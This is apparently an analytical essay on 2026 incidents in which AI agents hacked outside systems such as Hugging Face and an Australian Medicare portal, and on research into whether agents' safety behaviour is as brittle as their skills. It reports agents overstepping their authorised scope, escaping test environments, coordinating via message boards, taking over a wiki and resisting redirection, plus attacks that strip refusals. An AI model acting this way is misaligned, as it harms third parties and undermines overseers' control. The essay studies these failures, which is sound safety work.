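The agents did little harm compared with ordinary cybercrime. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists recent thefts of Australians' personal data, including those affecting 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank and about 900,000 customers of Origin Energy. None of the four incidents of 2026 is known to have exposed personal data on anything near that scale or to have destroyed anything of lasting value. But the agents did not set out to steal or destroy, so the incidents are weak evidence of how much harm the same abilities could do if used for a worse aim.

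Any list of incidents overstates how often agents misbehave, because nobody writes a report about an uneventful run. The investigations give some idea of the true rates:

| Test | Runs or agents | Runs or agents that took harmful action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 runs | 6 | 0.004% |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | tens of thousands of agents | about 700 | at most 3.5% |
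| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 runs | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 runs | 0 | 0% |

Mythos 5's rate in AISI's test is about 5,000 times Anthropic's overall rate, largely because the two measure different things. AISI gave every agent an open route to the internet and a hard task. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and its total does not show in how many of those runs Claude came across a real system to attack. The AISI runs were also not independent, since some agents reused what others had left behind.

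The rate of misbehaviour among agents that have the opportunity seems to matter more than the average across all agents. Only a few per cent of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but over 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board during the attack joined in. A developer who tested agents one at a time could have concluded that such behaviour was rare.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs. The documents do not include the number of other breaches found, so this case can't be used to estimate how often such breaches occur.

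### Whether clumsy agents gave early warning

Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable agents to reveal their faults before they have much power. The dates allow a rough test of that claim.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the agents' operator found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic | from April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
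| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Medicare | 19 June | by 12 August | 24 September |

AISI's case supports the claim. The agent drew attention to itself within three days, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. According to Cyber Daily, AISI published its account a week later, on 4 August.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack on its systems by the time it announced the breach on 16 July, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days after that, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers.

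The other breaches went unnoticed for weeks or months. Anthropic managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach the same way. Agents tend to attract attention when they disrupt something or look suspicious, and a successful break-in may do neither. The failures that people notice are therefore biased towards clumsy ones. The newsletter thezvi raises a similar doubt about OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments to report finished work, because people may not hear about agents that escape for other reasons.

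OpenAI did get early warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and the agents' clumsiness produced some of them:

- On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through to the internet and failed.
- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the research network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
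- On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the service they were using to communicate. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down.

OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. New agents had started another message board by the following evening, and the attack began three days later. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's report that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The warnings began nine weeks before the attack and continued until a week before it, so the sceptics were right that unreliable agents would expose themselves early, but the warnings did not prevent the attack.

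Warnings also spread slowly beyond the company that receives them. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Information Age's timeline, the agency took five days to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, which was three months after the breach.

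Even conspicuous behaviour by agents can stay out of public view. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode.

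The best evidence for the sceptics' view is that OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic, within three days, to find breaches dating back to April. A visible failure at one company exposed hidden ones at another, much as accident reports do in aviation.

### The pauses that followed

After the July outage, OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations for about two days. Its response to the Hugging Face attack was much broader. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off its research environments' access to outside networks. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Staff found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after the company had identified the problem.

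Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident database, says the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. AISI disabled internal access to the most capable models on 28 July and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027.

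Organisations restricted their agents after accidents, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But when OpenAI's agents damaged only its own systems, it patched the flaws and restarted the tests. It imposed broad restrictions only after the same kind of behaviour harmed another company.

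## Whether safe behaviour is as brittle as capability

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack was out of scope. Their respect for limits failed while their hacking skills held up. Sceptics mostly discuss the opposite case, in which an agent's skills fail before it can do much harm. But trained refusals and respect for limits may be no sturdier than those skills. The symmetry argument makes the point in four steps:

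1. Agents' skills fail when someone rewords a task, when the context grows long and when the setting is unfamiliar.
2. Safety behaviour comes from similar training methods, applied to the same network.
3. It should therefore fail in the same conditions.
4. Unreliability then removes a safeguard as well as a threat.

The argument leaves open which fails first. An agent is most dangerous when its limits have failed and its skills have not. Suppose both decay at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life model, with a half-life of S for skill and L for limits. If the two fail independently, the chance that an agent on a task of length t has broken its limits and is still on course is

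P(limits fail, skill holds) = (1 − 2^(−t/L)) × 2^(−t/S)

This chance is small on short tasks, because the limits rarely fail, and small on very long ones, because the skill does. It peaks in between:

| Half-life of skill | Half-life of limits | Highest chance | Task length at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 120 hours | 3.5% | 16.5 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 25% | 12 hours |
| 120 hours | 120 hours | 25% | 120 hours |
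| 120 hours | 12 hours | 72% | about 42 hours |

Making both skill and limits ten times more durable moves the peak to longer tasks but does not lower it, because its height depends only on the ratio between their durabilities. The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high, since an agent that loses track of its task may forget its limits and its plan together. Breaking a limit also does not necessarily cause harm.

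### Refusals at the start of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) gave an early reason to think that safe behaviour was more brittle than capability. It compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply, teaching the models to open with a refusal. Making a model without safety training more likely to open that way gave it a similar level of safety. A model that relies on its opening words looks safe in ordinary tests, but if a reply begins differently, little stops the rest of it from being harmful.

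*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) lists three causes. First, people usually begin a reply with the refusal, so the training examples do too. Second, to keep a model useful, developers limit how much safety training can change it, and a small change at the start is enough. Third, a model writes each word based on the words before it, so the opening influences everything that follows.

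Skill is different, because a model that solves a long problem has to get the later steps right as well. The difference is smaller for agents, because an agent starts a new reply after every tool result and could refuse each time.

Two later studies suggest that the weakness comes from the training method, not from what models can recognise. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs that a reply is unsafe grow stronger as the reply gets longer, although researchers could read them clearly only at certain positions in the text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It trained a model to assess a request before answering, and the effect of training spread across the whole assessment.

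### Refusing in chat and acting as an agent

Developers first taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so one test of brittleness is whether agents refuse them too. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) set agents 110 malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, that could be completed only by using several simulated tools. It also included chat versions of many of the tasks. GPT-4o refused 73% of the chat requests but only 50% of the similar agent requests. Refusal rates fell by about seven percentage points for each of three Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused most often of the three, went from 95.5% in chat to 88.6% as an agent, so the share of requests it did not refuse more than doubled, from 4.5% to 11.4%.

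The same study offers the most direct comparison of safety with skill. Under an attack that reduced its refusals to about 17%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on the harmful tasks it accepted, the same as on harmless versions of the tasks. This is strong evidence that a model can lose most of its refusals and keep its skill. It is weaker evidence about how the two decay in ordinary use, because the attack's designers wanted to remove refusals and keep the skill, and the tasks were fairly easy.

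Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran a larger test on six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models worked with simulated tools in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and software checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions. Most of the harmful scenarios also tried to manipulate the model. The standing instructions had a large effect:

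| Model | Runs with no forbidden call, instructions urging caution | Runs with no forbidden call, instructions urging tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 16% |

Even with the cautious instructions, about 5% of runs across the six models ended with a written refusal after the agent had already made a forbidden call. Some of these cases may be less bad than they look, since an agent that opens a file, realises what it contains and declines to pass it on is not refusing and complying at the same time. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the order of events does not always show what happened.

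Their records also include a run in which Claude recognised that a prompt was trying to manipulate it, resolved not to help, and then tried to read four sets of live passwords and keys. It wrote that the system's access controls would decide whether the user had permission, and in this run they blocked the request. A rough keyword search suggests that Claude noted the risk before going ahead in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs, so missing the danger was seldom the cause.

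### How much a refusal in chat predicts

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the transfer more carefully, with five open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote three versions of each request: one for chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure. They counted how often a model that had refused the chat version made an unsafe tool call in response to a matching version with tools. Without added pressure, the rate ranged from 10% to 52%.

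A model that ignored its safety training whenever it had tools would be just as likely to act unsafely on requests it refuses in chat as on those it accepts. The published rates are enough to calculate both figures:

| Model | Unsafe calls on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 48% |
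| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 14% |

Whatever makes Llama and Gemma refuse requests in chat also roughly halves their unsafe actions, but it makes little difference in Qwen. Command R's low rates of unsafe action are partly due to its reluctance to use tools, even for harmless work. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The failure of safety training to carry over explains only part of this gap. Only the versions with tools named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting, and agents are sensitive to wording in harmless tasks too. A model that answers the same request differently on different days would also produce a gap.

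Gupta and colleagues then looked for a signal inside the models that accompanies refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weak signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in most models, usually by stopping the model from using any tool. The models seem to have learned more about when not to act than about how to act safely once they have started.

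There is some evidence on the other side. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models a web address and asked for either a harmless summary of the page or help with something harmful. The models opened the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones, with an average of 62% for the latter, so they held back to some degree. The researchers then trained several models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no training on tools. In three cases, harmful tool use also fell while ordinary tool use remained intact. They did only one training run per case, and some harmful calls remained. Still, the result suggests that poor transfer is partly due to gaps in training that developers could narrow.

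### Drifting from an assigned goal

Refusal tests usually last a few steps. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents hold to instructions over a long run by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions set a goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over the following quarters the agent received news and emails that favoured a conflicting goal, such as profit, but never told it to change course. The researchers scored drift from the original goal on a scale of 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure.

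All four models drifted to some extent. When the instructions simply stated a profit goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced the scores significantly. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift increased as agents became more likely to repeat patterns in their own growing record.

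Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that tested models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over from runs in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Some identified the right goal and still failed to sell the investments that conflicted with it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift in all the stock-trading tests.

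This resembles the way a model's past arithmetic errors cause new ones. It matters for safety because a lapse that stays in the record can become a habit. Otherwise, sceptics could reply that random lapses are harmless to the world at large, since a long harmful plan requires an agent to ignore its limits repeatedly.

These studies are indirect evidence because the investment goals were instructions rather than trained safety rules. But Chen and colleagues define a coherent agent as one whose actions stay consistent with a single representation of its goal and plan. By that definition, an agent that forgets a user's limit has the same fault as one that forgets a step of its plan.

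Drift also weakens harmful goals. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to hold a goal over long contexts now reduces the risk of deception, and that steadier agents might be harder to correct. In one of their tests, for example, they rewrote the opening instructions midway through a run, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Qwen3 kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. An agent that keeps its first goal in this way would score well on a drift test but would be hard to redirect.

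### Narrow training with broad effects

Safety behaviour can also change when nobody is putting pressure on the agent. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose to the user. The training examples contained nothing else harmful. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of questions chosen to show the effect, while the original model almost never did. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a good reason, such as a security class.

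The model had apparently learned something general about how to treat people, not just a bad coding habit, and a small amount of training was enough to shift it. With poor transfer between chat and tools, safety training affects too little of a model's behaviour, whereas the weakness here is that harmful training affected too much. A developer who adjusts an agent for one job could therefore change its conduct in situations that no one thinks to test. The finding also offers some hope, because good conduct might spread from narrow training in the same way.

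### Two arguments that the symmetry fails

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. When an agent has a false belief about chemistry or computers, its predictions fail, and it learns better beliefs from the failures. Those beliefs also work in new settings, because the same facts hold there. Nothing corrects a wrong goal in this way, because an agent can pursue one and still succeed at everything it tries. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced skills general enough for spaceflight, but people did not come to care about having as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception.

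Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the opposite in a 2024 essay, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. He reasoned that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, just as most people can recognise a good meal that they couldn't cook. Language models also read a lot of text about what people value, and learn those values before they can act competently. Their grasp of human values should therefore hold up better in unfamiliar situations than their skills do. On this view, an agent operating far from its training is more likely to mean well but act incompetently than to pursue harmful goals with skill.

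The experiments on agents support Millidge's view of what models know. Claude usually noted the risk before its unsafe calls, and the agents at Hugging Face recognised that their attack was unethical. But the experiments do not show that this knowledge controls what an agent does. A model can judge conduct well and still behave badly if its training rewarded something else.

Soares's argument applies fairly concretely to how agents learn. A mistake in a program makes a test fail, so training corrects it. Crossing a limit often produces no error and sometimes helps the agent finish the job, as it did for the agent that deleted an irreplaceable directory. Training that rewards only the result may therefore make agents more skilled while weakening their restraint.

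Developers can supply the missing correction by penalising violations. In Princeton HAL's results, rule-breaking fell much more than consistency improved, which suggests that they have done so. Safety behaviour can therefore improve faster than at least one part of reliability, which neither a strict symmetry nor the simplest reading of Soares would predict. But rare, severe violations persist. Wrong charges and refunds are usually calculation errors, so some of the improvement comes from better arithmetic rather than greater restraint.

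Soares and Millidge were mainly concerned with systems far more capable than these. Soares expects the trouble to begin when a system's abilities extend well beyond its training, and customer-service tests provide little evidence about that. Millidge's argument is also about values in general, and a refusal learned from examples may be a poor proxy for them.

### One success against no failures

Even if skill and restraint were equally reliable, the consequences would differ, because an agent that can retry needs its skill to work only once (a high pass@k), while a safeguard has to work every time (a high pass^k). If each works 95% of the time, independently, over 20 occasions, the skill is practically certain to succeed at least once, but the safeguard has only a 36% chance of holding throughout.

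The difference grows the more an agent is used. To have a 99% chance of no lapse over 1,000 occasions, an agent's safeguards must fail on no more than about one in 100,000 occasions.

These calculations assume that the model's own restraint is the only protection. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocks forbidden calls before they take effect. It did not detectably reduce how often the models attempted these calls, but it cut leaks of private data by 6 to 31 percentage points under ordinary instructions. Such a filter has gaps, but its rules still apply when a request is reworded. Sceptics who rely on outside controls therefore have a stronger argument than those who rely on an agent's good behaviour.

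In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The symmetry argument would lead one to expect this failure, even in a model that OpenAI had considered capable enough to plan a release. The decision also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will hold back agents they cannot depend on. OpenAI found this fault in testing, but testing would probably miss a lapse that occurs once in 100,000 occasions.

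### Comparing the two in one agent

Most of these studies measured either skill or restraint, or measured the two on different tasks. A direct comparison would follow both through the same run. Researchers could ask an agent to move a company's records from one database to another, and lengthen the job from 10 necessary actions to several hundred. Software would check three things along the way:

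- whether the agent transfers each record correctly, which measures skill
- whether it obeys a limit in its opening instructions, such as leaving the payroll files alone
- whether it respects a limit that only its safety training supplies, such as not using a password it happens to find.

The two limits distinguish forgetting an instruction from a failure of safety training. Crossing a limit should save the agent a lot of work in half the runs and no work in the other half. If violations are equally common in both halves, the agent is probably forgetting the limit. If they are more common where crossing it saves work, the agent is more likely to be choosing to break the limit to make the task easier.

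The job and the limits also need to be matched for difficulty. If the agent transfers 80% of records correctly in a short job but respects the limits 99.9% of the time, a similar fall in both could mean very different things, so the researchers would have to compare hazard rates rather than raw scores. Running many copies from several points in the job, as Zhao suggests, would separate real decay from the effect of harder steps. Repeating the experiment with reworded instructions and renamed tools would compare robustness in the same way, much as Gupta and colleagues did with matched requests.

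The most useful result would be how often capability and safe behaviour fail in the same run. Suppose an agent fails at its task in 40% of long runs and breaks a safety limit in 10%. If the failures are independent, the agent breaks the limit and still completes the task in 6% of runs. If it breaks the limit only in runs where it also fails at the task, that figure is zero, and the sceptics' reassurance mostly holds for this kind of work. If it breaks the limit only in runs where it completes the task, the figure is 10%, and better skills would not make the agent any safer.
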